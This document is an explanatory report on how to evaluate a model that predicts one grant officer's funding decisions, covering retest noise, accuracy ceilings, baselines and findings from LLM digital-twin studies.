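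A third study looked at whether self-knowledge makes a practical difference. Participants chose one of three songs from descriptions, then listened to all three. Those with a larger gap between their stated and fitted weights were not reliably more likely to choose a song that wasn't their favourite. Among participants who did choose wrongly, those with a larger gap tended to lose more enjoyment, but the correlation was weak (0.22) and the researchers had not fully specified the analysis in advance.

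### Reasons given case by case

A file more often contains a reason for one decision, such as "accounts unclear", than weights that summarise many decisions. Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) studied such reasons in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*. They had 86 people choose between two lotteries in each of 20 problems, with real money at stake, and write a short explanation after every choice.

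The researchers had prepared a list of 47 possible reasons, such as preferring the lottery with the better worst outcome, each with a formal rule for determining which lottery it favoured. They used a language model to classify which reasons each explanation expressed, then counted each of those reasons as a vote for the lottery it favoured. The winning lottery was the one the person had chosen in about 95% of trials.

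That figure shows that people's explanations fit their choices, and that a language model can extract them. It does not show that the reasons produced the choices, because someone who chose on a whim would also find a justification that fits. People sometimes even justify a choice they never made, an effect called choice blindness. A better test is whether the reasons given for some choices help predict others. On this test, predictions based on the written reasons were a modest 0 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than predictions based on every reason consistent with the person's choices. The written reasons were also a narrower set, which suggests that the explanations help rule out reasons that match a choice only by coincidence.

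The reasons people gave depended far more on the problem than on the person. In a statistical model of which reasons appeared, the variation was 3.58 between problems and 0.32 between people. Knowing which reasons an individual generally gave did not help predict their choices, with accuracy at 65.1%, the same as for the average of all participants. Knowing which reasons people generally gave for the particular problem raised accuracy to 76.3%.

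This is a problem for anyone who hopes to describe a person with one list of priorities. Lotteries probably exaggerate the problem, since they leave little room for personal values, and the researchers took most of their lottery problems from a set designed to provoke different responses. Grant officers may well differ more from each other. Still, the foundation should ask for priorities separately for each kind of application, because the officer may care most about track record when judging building projects and about need when judging food aid.

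The timing of people's explanations also matters. Fuławka and colleagues acknowledge that people partly reconstruct their reasons when they explain a choice afterwards. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* analysed 44,038 transcripts of people speaking while they made risky choices, and found that the transcripts predicted behaviour better than classic cognitive models or neural networks did. This supports Ericsson and Simon's case for collecting thoughts as they occur. The foundation could ask the officer to think aloud while assessing a few live applications, although this might make the officer more systematic than usual.

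### Why the question should come before the decision

Priorities can shift while a person is deciding. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked people to choose between two job offers and measured how much they liked each attribute before, during and after the choice. As they decided, people came to like the attributes of the winning offer more and those of the losing offer less. Psychologists call this a coherence shift, because preferences come to fit the emerging decision. It happened whether or not one attribute strongly favoured an offer.

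In *The Elasticity of Preferences*, people repeated the same kind of task six to eight weeks later. By then, their preferences had returned to nearly their original levels. Those preferences then shifted again to support whichever option people chose the second time.

Some of an apparent shift in ratings can be due to random variation. A person may give an option an unusually low rating and then choose it anyway. The next rating will probably be higher even if the person's opinion of the option hasn't changed. Researchers can check for this by collecting both ratings before the choice. *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* (Lee and Holyoak, 2021) reviews this objection and reports that several later studies found larger changes when the choice came between the ratings, so random variation does not explain the whole shift.

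The effect can be small. In Lee and Holyoak's first experiment, people rated snacks, chose between pairs of them and rated them again. The gap between chosen and rejected snacks typically widened by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, and by more when the choice was close. Ratings of how pleasurable the snacks were shifted by about 1 point in favour of the chosen one. People were rating the snacks, not how much pleasure should count, so these results provide little evidence about how much stated weights shift.

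If the officer states their priorities just after refusing an expensive project, they may rate cost as more important than they would have before the decision. The tester would then compare the decision with priorities it had helped to shape, and would overestimate how well the two agree. Asking for the priorities before the decision avoids this and takes no extra work. It is too late to do that for decisions already in the log, but the foundation can still ask before the officer rereads the 60 test files to confirm them, ideally some weeks after their last round of grants.

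Morris and colleagues, like Cash and Oppenheimer, asked people for their priorities after the choices, because they wanted to know whether people could describe what they had just done. A shift in priorities during the choices may have raised both studies' figures somewhat. The effect was probably not large in Cash and Oppenheimer's study, since the weights people stated in one session predicted their choices in the other session almost as well as those in the same session.

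A later question, "What did you go by in these decisions?", is still useful if the tester keeps the answer separate from the earlier one. The tester should also record the date of each answer. *Positive Illusions* (2005) followed graduating students through a year of job hunting and found that they believed their stated preferences had been more consistent than they really were. An officer who says "I've always put need second" may be making the same mistake.

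### The officer's two sets of weights

The officer divided the 100 points before seeing any files. They now choose one application from each invented pair, and the pairs cover the ranges stated in the original question. A program then fits weights to the choices.

| Criterion | Stated weight | Weight implied by choices |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | 40 | 55 |
| Need | 30 | 10 |
| Cost | 20 | 25 |
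| Local benefit | 10 | 10 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.73, but with only four criteria, two unrelated sets of weights would match at least this well about one time in seven. The correlation also doesn't show the large disagreement about need, which has a third of the influence the officer claims for it. The officer overstates a minor consideration and understates the main one, much as Slovic and Lichtenstein described.

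The difference between the stated and implied weights can change a decision. Suppose two applicants are equal on cost and local benefit. The first has the best possible track record but serves people with the least need. The second has a track record two-fifths of the way up the range but serves people with the greatest need. The second wins by 46 points to 40 under the stated weights, but the first wins by 55 to 32 under the implied weights. A model built from the officer's description would therefore fund a different applicant than a model built from the officer's choices.

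The officer may still be right about their own priorities. The tester may have scored need by the poverty of the district, while the officer means how badly people would manage without the project. The officer may also treat need as a threshold, refusing anything below a certain level and ignoring differences above it. In that case need matters a great deal, but a weighted sum describes its role badly. The fitted weight could also be inaccurate, particularly if the officer made few choices or made them inconsistently. Repeating the fit on random halves of the choices would show whether the 10 for need is stable. If none of these explanations holds, the officer probably does give need less weight than they say.

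The foundation can use the stated priorities in the meantime, as long as it treats them as hypotheses. An officer who gives need 30 points and local benefit 10 is predicting that raising need from its lowest to its highest level should help an application three times as much as the same improvement in local benefit. Until the foundation tests that prediction against the officer's choices, a model that repeats the 40/30/20/10 split has matched only what the officer says.

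## How often people agree with themselves

A perfect score on the 60 test cases may be impossible for any model, because the officer might have decided some of them differently on another day. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this occasion noise in their book *Noise*. To judge whether an 80% match is good, the foundation needs to know how much the officer's own answers vary, so it asks the officer to decide some of the cases again.

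### Designing the retest

The repeated cases need the same mix of easy and difficult decisions as the test, because a retest on easy cases alone would overstate how consistent people are. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They repeated six of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two experiments, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time to three pairs on which almost everyone agreed, but only 86 to 88% of the time to three pairs that divided opinion.

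Drawing the repeated cases at random from the test set avoids this problem. The foundation can also repeat some of the 140 cases it used to build the model, as long as they resemble the test cases, because the retest measures the officer and not the model.

The best delay before asking people to judge the same items again is a compromise, because they agree with themselves more if they remember their first verdicts and less if their views have changed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of when people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them, used a three-day delay. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, waited at least two weeks before repeating 88 survey questions. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, waited about seven months. For grant applications, a few months would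 be safer than a few days.

The tester also has to hide the earlier answers. Boerstler and colleagues also disguised the repeated pairs. They swapped the left and right patients, shuffled the order of the patients' features, and mixed the repeats with dozens of new pairs. An application is harder to disguise, but the tester can remove the applicant's name and mix old files with unfamiliar ones. After each decision, the tester can ask whether the officer remembered the earlier verdict. If agreement is much higher on the remembered cases, memory may have inflated the overall figure.

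Everything else should stay the same in the retest. Toubia and colleagues' survey included experiments in which different people saw different versions of a question, and each person saw the same version again when retested. The officer should likewise see only the information recorded for the original decision, because otherwise a sensible response to new information would count as inconsistency.

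### What retests have found

The percentages in this table measure different things, so they do not rank the groups by consistency.

| Study | Repeated task | People | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Choosing between two chatbot replies | 10 | Same reply preferred both times | 68% |
| Toubia and colleagues | 88 survey questions in 17 tasks | 2,058 | Average closeness of the two answers | 82% |
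| Boerstler and colleagues | Kidney choices that divided opinion | 52 | Share of answers that were the person's usual one | 86–88% |
| Ulery and colleagues | Comparing fingerprints | 72 | Same conclusion both times | About 90% |

Agreement was lowest in the chatbot study, where the ten participants preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 repeated comparisons. They chose the same reply again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%) when they had first called it slightly better, and in 34 of 46 (73.9%) when they had called it much better. The gap fits the pattern in the kidney studies, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance. Participants could also answer that the replies were about the same, so some mismatches may have been ties rather than reversals. The researchers nevertheless considered the slight preferences too unreliable and tested their prediction model only on the strong ones.

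Toubia and colleagues' figure of 82% includes partial credit. A yes/no answer scores 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't, but an answer on a scale loses points in proportion to how far it moves. Someone who changes from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale still scores 75%. Random answers score 59% on this measure, so 82% represents less consistency than it would for yes/no questions alone. The sample may also overstate how consistent people are in general, because about a fifth of those who completed the first survey did not complete the fourth, and those who stayed may have been more careful.

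The kidney figures are also higher than retest agreement would be. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten gives their usual answer 80% of the time, but two of those ten answers, picked at random, have only a 64% chance of matching. The averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report imply that two answers from the same person matched about 80% of the time for the divisive pairs.

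People varied widely in how consistent they were. On the divisive pairs, some gave their usual answer every time and others only half the time. Only 5 of the 52 people were fully consistent on all six repeated pairs. An average from other people is therefore a poor substitute for retesting the officer.

Carelessness does not seem to explain most of the variation. On one divisive pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they went against their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual answer. People were also less consistent when the weights fitted to their own choices rated the two patients nearly equal. The officer will therefore probably reverse decisions most often on close calls, however carefully the officer reads the files.

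Ulery and colleagues found that trained fingerprint examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same person and 90.1% of their decisions that they did not. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive", so fewer than half were outright reversals. I would not assume that a grants officer reaches 90%, because whether two prints match has a correct answer, whereas two careful officers could disagree about an application without either being mistaken.

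### Telling noise from a change of mind

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers showed the same six pairs twice in every session, which can help to separate noise from lasting change. People have little time to change their minds between answers given minutes apart, so a mismatch within a session is probably noise, while a mismatch between sessions could be either. If the officer agrees with their earlier decisions as often after six months as after one, lasting change probably explains little of the disagreement.

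Keswani and colleagues also fitted a set of weights to each person's choices in each session. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the two sets' predictions agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Even people whose answers were stable came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have grown tired and stopped reading the rest of each description, or practice may have helped them decide what they cared about. A personalised model should reflect a considered change but not the effects of fatigue, and both can produce the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons as well.

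The direction of the reversals offers a simple check on whether they are noise. If they all are, refusals should turn into grants about as often as grants turn into refusals, even though this officer refuses 70% of applications. If there were eight reversals and all went the same way, noise would be an unlikely explanation, because it would produce that result less than once in a hundred times. If all eight were refusals that became grants, the officer might have become more generous, or might be more generous when no money is at stake. An even split is weaker evidence for noise than a one-sided split is against it, because real changes of mind about different kinds of application can cancel out.

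The tester can then show the officer both answers to each reversed case and ask which they stand by and what changed. "I could go either way" suggests noise, while "I now think we should fund more new groups" suggests a change of view. The officer may have come up with the explanation after the fact, so it is more convincing if their other recent decisions show the same shift.

If the officer's views are changing, the foundation needs to repeat both the retest and the test of the model, because last year's score may no longer apply. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's choices. The average error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted weights were both unstable than for people who were stable on both. For the unstable group, a model trained on one session also tended to get worse as more time passed, with a clear trend in three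 of four tests.

### Why the ceiling can be higher than retest agreement

Suppose the officer gives their usual answer to a yes/no case with probability *p*, which is at least one half, and each decision is independent of the last. The two decisions match if the officer gives the usual answer both times or the other answer both times, so retest agreement is

*r* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

A model that always gives the officer's usual answer will match any one of the officer's decisions with probability *p*. If *p* is 0.90, the model matches a decision 90% of the time, while the officer matches their own earlier decision 82% of the time. A model that also copied the officer's inconsistency, by randomly giving the usual answer only 90% of the time, would match 82% of the time too.

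Real applications vary in difficulty, so *p* differs from case to case. Let *q* = 2*p* − 1, which is 1 when the officer is certain to give the same answer every time and 0 when both answers are equally likely. For a single case, retest agreement is then (1 + *q*²)/2, and the ceiling is (1 + *q*)/2.

Over a set of cases, the retest tells the foundation the average of *q*², which is 2*r* − 1, but the ceiling depends on the average of *q*. Since *q* lies between 0 and 1, its average can't be lower than the average of *q*² or higher than the square root of that average. It follows that

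*r* ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2*r* − 1)) ÷ 2.

With retest agreement of 0.80, the ceiling on a model's agreement with the officer lies between 0.80 and 0.887. It is 0.80 if the officer is certain about 60% of the cases and tosses a coin for the other 40%. The officer then repeats all of the certain decisions and half of the coin tosses, and no model can do better because coin tosses are unpredictable. The ceiling is 0.887 if all cases are equally noisy and the officer gives the usual answer to each 88.7% of the time.

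Participants in the larger experiment by Boerstler and colleagues were nearer the top of this range. On the divisive pairs, two answers from the same person matched about 80% of the time, and people gave their usual answer 86 to 88% of the time. The second figure slightly overestimates the ceiling, because the researchers identified each person's usual answer from the same responses they were scoring.

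The calculation assumes that each case has only two possible answers, that the officer's two decisions are independent, and that *p* stays the same between them. It also assumes that the repeated cases are representative of the test. If the officer remembers earlier answers, the estimated ceiling is too high. If the officer's views change between the two decisions, the estimate is too low for a model that the foundation scores against the original decisions. The ceiling is an average over many cases, so a model could exceed it by chance on a test of 60.

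Many reports on digital twins divide the twin's accuracy by the person's retest accuracy. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, cite ratios of 86% for Stanford's simulations of 1,052 people and 87.7% for the original Twin-2K-500 twins. A ratio of 100% means the twin matches the person's answers as often as the person's own retest does, so the best possible model can score higher. If retest agreement on yes/no questions were 80% and every question were equally noisy, that model would score 111%.

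The prediction model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the strongly preferred reply 72.8% of the time, and people repeated their own strong preferences 73.9% of the time. Treating 73.9% as the model's limit would be the same confusion, because the ceiling could be as high as 85% even if every mismatch in the retest was a full reversal.

### The correction for ratings

If the officer scores applications from 1 to 10, the tester can measure agreement with a correlation. Each score then consists of a stable part, which the officer would give again, and noise. If the noise is independent and equally large both times, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the stable share of their variance. A model that predicted the stable part perfectly would therefore have a correlation with one set of the officer's scores of

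ceiling for a correlation = √(retest correlation).

Dividing the model's correlation by this ceiling estimates how well it tracks the stable part of the scores.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, calculated a retest correlation for 49 of the repeated Twin-2K-500 questions. They first subtracted the average answer to each question. Otherwise, people would seem to agree with themselves partly because almost everyone gives high answers to some questions. The remaining correlation was 0.612, and its square root, about 0.78, is the ceiling for a model's correlation. Dividing by this ceiling corrects a model's correlation of 0.40 to 0.51.

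When a paper reports squared correlations, the ceiling is the retest correlation itself, here 0.612. Comparing a squared correlation with 0.78 would make a model look worse than it is.

Ahn and colleagues also used people's earlier answers to predict their later ones. The earlier answers recovered only 58% of the stable variation in how a person responds to a particular question, because those answers are noisy too. As with yes/no decisions, a perfect model could predict a person's answers better than the person's own answers from another occasion do.

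The correlation also stays the same if the officer marks every application one point lower the second time. The tester should therefore compare the average scores too, especially if the foundation funds everything above a fixed mark.

### The officer's retest

The officer decided the 60 test files a second time while confirming them, and these second decisions serve as the retest. The foundation leaves out the 20 most recent cases because the officer remembered many of them. The officer repeated the original decision in 32 of the other 40, so retest agreement is 80%. Five of the eight reversals changed a refusal to a grant and three changed a grant to a refusal, a split that noise would often produce.

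If the assumptions hold and the recent cases are about as difficult as the rest, the best possible model would match between 48 and 53 of the 60 test decisions on average. But 40 cases give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for the officer's retest agreement runs from about 65% to 90%, so the ceiling on the model's agreement could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. Repeating another 120 cases would narrow the interval for retest agreement to about 73% to 86% if the officer still repeated 80% of decisions. The foundation could take those cases from the 140 it used to build the model, though the officer might reasonably object to the extra work.

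The retest also compared live decisions with decisions on paper, so some reversals may have happened because the officer was no longer spending real money. Having the officer decide some of the files on paper again would help check this. If the two paper decisions agree much more often than the live and paper decisions do, the setting probably explains part of the inconsistency.

Separating clear cases from close ones gives a more precise ceiling without requiring the officer to read more cases. Suppose the officer marked 16 of the 40 cases as close before seeing the original verdicts, and seven of the eight reversals were among them. That means the officer repeated 23 of the 24 clear decisions but only 9 of the 16 close ones. Applying the formula to each group and averaging the results, weighted by group size, lowers the top of the range from 89% to 86%. For the close cases alone, the ceiling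 is between 56% and 68%, so a model that matches 60% of the officer's close decisions may already be near the limit.

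## Scoring agreement against what a generic model would get

The retest estimates the highest score a model could get on the officer's 60 cases. The tester also needs to know how well a model can score without learning anything about the officer, because almost anybody would decide some of the cases as the officer did.

### Four ways to score agreement

Raw agreement is the share of held-out cases in which the model gives the same answer as the person. It works well for yes/no decisions but is too strict for rating scales, because a model that answers 6 when the person answered 7 scores no better than one that answers 1.

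For ratings, researchers often give partial credit, as Toubia and colleagues did in their retest:

score = 1 − (average error ÷ range of the scale).

Partial credit can make an uninformed model look good. If someone's ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a model that always answers 50 will be off by 25 points on average and still score 0.75.

Dividing by retest agreement, as many reports on digital twins do, can also make a weak model look good. Suppose a model matches 72% of the officer's decisions, and the officer made the same decision 80% of the time when retested. The model then scores 90%, but a rule that refuses every application, which matches 70% of the decisions, scores 88%.

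The share of the gap closed takes the baseline into account:

share of the gap closed = (model − baseline) ÷ (ceiling − baseline).

With a baseline of 70% and a ceiling of 80%, a model that matches 72% of decisions closes only 20% of the gap between them. This share is zero when the model does no better than the baseline, and negative when it does worse. When the baseline and the ceiling are close together, a small error in either changes the share a lot, so the tester should report the raw figures too.

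### Two correlations that measure different things

For ratings, researchers also report correlations between the personalised models' answers and people's real answers. They calculate these either across many questions for one person or across many people for one question.

Suppose a survey asks people to rate how important honesty is and how enjoyable it is to wait in a queue. Nearly everyone rates honesty high and queueing low. A generic model that answers 6 and 2 for everybody will therefore have a high correlation across questions with almost any individual's answers. But because it gives everyone the same rating for honesty, it can't distinguish people who value honesty more from those who value it less, and its correlation across people is effectively zero.

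This also happens with real data. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had a model predict the five main personality traits of 1,052 people. When the model received only demographic facts, the correlation between its predictions and a person's actual scores across the five traits averaged 0.73. Its average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as if the model had given everyone the average score for each trait.

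Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both correlations for twins of the Twin-2K-500 participants. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce. The correlations across questions were medium to large. In a further study of personality, they remained higher than the correlations across people even when the model received no information about the person.

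The foundation has only one officer, so it cannot calculate a correlation across people. It could ask other grant officers to decide the same files and check whether the model matches this officer where their decisions differ from his or hers. If no other officers are available, it can use the unpersonalised model instead. For yes/no decisions, the foundation finds the cases on which the two models differ and counts how often each matches the officer. For ratings, it can use a regression to predict the officer's scores from both models' scores and see whether the personalised model's scores improve the prediction. Subtracting the unpersonalised model's scores from both the officer's and the personalised model's, then correlating the results, is unsafe because subtracting the same numbers from both sets can itself create a correlation. A swap test, which gives the model another person's records,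 provides a further check.

### What interviews and surveys add

Park and colleagues based their simulations on a set of surveys and a two-hour interview conducted by an AI. The surveys included core questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and participants answered them again two weeks later. In the November 2026 version, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the answers to 150 of these questions. The researchers withheld the answer it had to predict each time, and they had removed 27 questions that nearly duplicated ones in the interview.

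The last two columns of the table follow from the first. The gap runs from the demographic model to retest agreement.

| Predictor | Agreement | Divided by retest agreement | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | −6% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 with surveys | 69.3% | 87% | 47% |
| Opus 5.5 with interviews | 69.4% | 87% | 47% |
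| Opus 5.5 with both | 72.8% | 92% | 65% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Demographic facts added only about one percentage point over the most common answer, while the interviews and surveys together added another twelve. The share of 65% describes this substantial gain better than the ratio of 92%, since even the demographic model has a ratio of 76%.

The share may still be too high, because the ceiling can exceed retest agreement. When there are several possible answers, the ceiling can be as high as the square root of retest agreement, here about 89%, because people cannot repeat their usual answer more often than they repeat any answer at all. With a ceiling of 89%, the model with both sources closes about 43% of the gap.

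For 200 participants, Park and colleagues also compared each simulation's answers with the person's own and with those of a generic model that had no information about the person. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic model 75% of the time and with the person 61%. Simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed with the generic model 64% of the time and with the person 73%. A foundation with one officer can make this comparison too.

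The results were different when participants divided real money in five economic games. The average error was 0.27 of the range for the demographic simulations and 0.29 for those with interviews and surveys, a difference that chance could explain. Predicting the sample's average choice in each game gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own retest gave 0.21. The researchers also trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers and choices. Its errors were lower, at 0.24 to 0.25, but this came from predicting nearly the same choice for everyone, so a tester who looked only at the error would have preferred the model that distinguished least between people.

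An earlier analysis with the older model GPT-4o gave different figures, including the 86% ratio to retest agreement that Wang and colleagues cite. After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the researchers co-founded a company that develops such simulations. The researchers have not released the interviews, so outsiders cannot rebuild the simulations that depend on them.

### Nineteen new studies

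*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a large Columbia study published in *Science Advances* in 2026, tested twins on questions less closely related to the information used to build them. The researchers invited Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions for each participant, using all of that person's earlier answers, only 14 demographic facts, or no personal information.

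| Information about the person | Score with partial credit | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers made its partial-credit score only slightly higher than with no personal information, and any gain over giving it 14 demographic facts could be due to chance. The answers did raise the correlation across people, though it stayed low.

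The researchers give an example in which the correlation rises while the error stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographic facts answers 3 for both, so it is one point out each time. A model with full records answers 3 and 5, which is still one point out each time but puts the two people in the right order. That would help a researcher who wants to know which people feel less in control, but not a foundation that funds every application above a fixed mark, unless it first corrected the model's tendency to score too high.

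The study identified five distortions in the twins' answers:

- **Too little individuality.** Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were 0.175 of the scale from those of the model without personal information and 0.252 from those of its own person.
- **Stereotyping.** Twins were closer still to the model with only demographic facts, at 0.132.
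- **Unequal accuracy.** Predictions were better for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views.
- **Ideological bias.** Twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of technology such as hiring algorithms.
- **Excessive rationality.** Twins tended to have perfect knowledge where people did not, and to choose the answers a careful reasoner would give.

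A tester who looks only at average accuracy could miss all of these. The most relevant risk for the officer's model is that its judgements resemble those of any well-informed, reasonable grants officer and reflect few of this officer's peculiarities.

### Why the two studies disagree

Toubia and colleagues found a retest score of 0.82 on other questions. If participants had repeated their answers in the Columbia studies equally closely, the full records would have closed about 3% of the gap between the score from demographic facts and the retest score. The Stanford study's figure was 65%. The comparison is rough because the retest score comes from different questions, but the difference is too large to ignore.

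Much of the difference between the Stanford and Columbia results probably comes from how closely the evidence matched the test. In the Stanford study by Park and colleagues, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten more. The surveys also contained related questions. For example, the model's input for predicting someone's view of sex before marriage included that person's view of sex between young teenagers. The Columbia participants responded to new material on subjects their earlier answers may not have covered. The economic games support this explanation, since the interviews and surveys gave the Stanford simulations no advantage there either.

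The baselines also differed. Columbia's demographic model received 14 facts, including income, education and religion, while Stanford's received only age, gender, race, political ideology and party. A stronger baseline leaves less room for improvement from the rest of a person's records. The published correlations are even less comparable, because Stanford calculated them across questions and Columbia across people.

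Stanford used a newer model, which may account for some of the difference. But the Columbia researchers also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek models and Centaur, a model trained to predict human behaviour. Their best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off.

The foundation has one advantage over both groups of researchers, because it builds its model from the same kind of decision the model has to predict. Its records should therefore be more informative than a life story or a personality test. The baseline may also be stronger, because an unpersonalised model can recognise a hopeless budget without the officer's records.

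### Newer models and unusual people

A model can reproduce a group's answers perfectly without any information about the individuals in it. Wang and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that a set of accurate predictions is shuffled among the participants. The average and spread of the answers stay the same, but each prediction is now unrelated to the person it is assigned to. In their tests on 12 reconstructed behavioural studies, twins could reproduce average effects while providing little information about which people differed from the average. They also tested a political study in which people's party was directly relevant. Newer models and richer information improved some aspects of performance, but did not reliably reduce the number of human answers that researchers would need.

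Zhang and Ma found a similar split between matching the group and predicting individuals. They tested six models on 17 Twin-2K-500 tasks: DeepSeek V3-0324, V3.1 and V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen 2.5 Max. V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 effects found in the human sample, while the others reproduced between 5 and 7. Yet the older V3-0324 and V3.1 predicted individuals most accurately, at about 72%, though all six models scored between 67.8% and 72.0%. All six tended to predict too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones. Correcting the models' average answer to each question improved the match with the group but hardly changed the correlations across people.

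This pull towards the middle causes the largest errors for people with unusual answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* had GPT-4 and three small models, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, complete a personality questionnaire as each of 125 Facebook users, based on their posts. In one version of the test, GPT-4's average error for openness to experience was 0.50 on a five-point scale, against 0.68 for a random draw from the general population's scores. But its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most of these users had high scores, so rating people as open was usually accurate. Gemma and Llama had a slightly lower average error than GPT-4, at 0.47, without reading any posts.

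These models are old, so the paper's figures are a poor guide to what a current one could do. The method is still useful because it finds failures that don't show up in an average. The foundation can apply it by scoring the applications the officer funded separately from those the officer refused.

A study at St Petersburg State University found that accuracy also depends on the characteristic being predicted. Researchers interviewed 645 people and had five models predict 38 psychological measures from the interviews, according to CNews' *Ученые СПбГУ выяснили, какие психологические особенности человека способен воспроизводить ИИ*. The models did better on religiosity and extraversion, which people reveal fairly directly when they talk about themselves, than on hidden anxiety or ideas about fairness. They also portrayed people as kinder and more honest than their questionnaires indicated.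 For some measures, a shorter, more relevant selection from the interview worked better than a longer one. The article includes neither the models' names nor accuracy figures, so the size of these effects is unclear.

A model of an idealised officer might fund applications the real officer would refuse. To look for this, the tester can check whether most of the model's errors go in the same direction.

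### The officer's main result

The personalised model matches the officer on 48 of the 60 held-out decisions, or 80%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from 68% to 88%. Refusing everything would have matched 42 decisions, or 70%, six fewer than the model.

To judge that lead, the tester compares the model and the rule case by case. They give the same answer on 46 cases, so those cases can't show which is better. On the other 14, the model recommends a grant and the rule refuses. The officer funded 10 of these applications and refused 4. If the model and the rule were equally good, each of the 14 cases would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least this uneven would occur 18% of the time (exact *p* = 0.18). The result is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence that the model does better than a rule that ignores the applications.

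The same figures show where the model fails.

| Officer's decision | Cases | Model matches | "Always refuse" matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 42 | 38 (90%) | 42 (100%) |
| Funded | 18 | 10 (56%) | 0 (0%) |
| All | 60 | 48 (80%) | 42 (70%) |

The model misses 8 of the 18 projects that the officer funded. Whether it is still an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the officer reviews every recommended grant but no refusals, the 4 wrong grants just take some time to read, while the 8 wrong refusals leave deserving applicants without funding.

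The share of the gap closed depends heavily on the ceiling, which the officer's retest agreement of 80% puts somewhere between 80% and 88.7%. The model closes the whole gap if the ceiling is 80%, but only about half of it (10 of 18.7 percentage points) if the ceiling is 88.7%. The uncertainty in the model's own score matters even more. At 68% the model would do worse than refusing everything, and at 88% it would close nearly the whole gap even with the higher ceiling.

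The personalised model could beat the rule without any help from the officer's records, so the foundation should repeat the case-by-case comparison with the unpersonalised model. If the unpersonalised model matched 46 or 47 decisions, most of the personalised model's lead over the rule would come from general competence.

### How many cases one person needs

Studies of digital twins can average over hundreds or thousands of people, which makes the group's score precise even when each person's score is not. If Park and colleagues had studied only one participant, their 150 questions would have measured that person's agreement with the model to within about seven percentage points. The foundation has 60 cases, which gives a margin of about ten points. It would need about 240 cases to halve that margin.

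Comparing two predictors case by case is more efficient than comparing two separate percentages, because it removes the variation in difficulty between cases. Confirming a modest lead still takes many cases. If the model is really ten percentage points better than "always refuse", and the two differ as often as they did here, a test needs 180 to 200 cases to have an 80% chance of producing a *p*-value below 0.05.

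The foundation has 200 decisions and can test on all of them by cross-validation. It divides them into five groups of 40, builds a model from four groups and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each group has been the test group. Each model needs a new profile, written by someone who hasn't used the decisions held back to test that model. The officer also has to confirm the other 140 decisions. The five models share much of their material, so the 200 results are slightly less informative than 200 independent tests of a single model.

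New decisions offer a cleaner test. When an application arrives, the foundation stores the model's prediction where the officer can't see it, then compares it with the officer's decision once that is made. This takes longer, but it gives the officer nothing extra to read, and the model can't have learned the answer from the records. The foundation should fix the number of cases in advance. If it checks the result after every decision and stops as soon as the model looks good, it will sometimes declare success because of a lucky run.

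### Scoring only the confident answers

If the model gives a probability with each answer, the foundation can use it only for the applications on which it is confident and pass the rest to the officer. The tester then reports the share of applications that the model answers and its agreement on those applications.

Suppose the foundation decides before the test to accept answers with a probability of at least 90%.

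| Cases | Number | Model matches | "Always refuse" matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least 90% | 35 | 32 (91%) | 30 (86%) |
| Lower probability | 25 | 16 (64%) | 12 (48%) |

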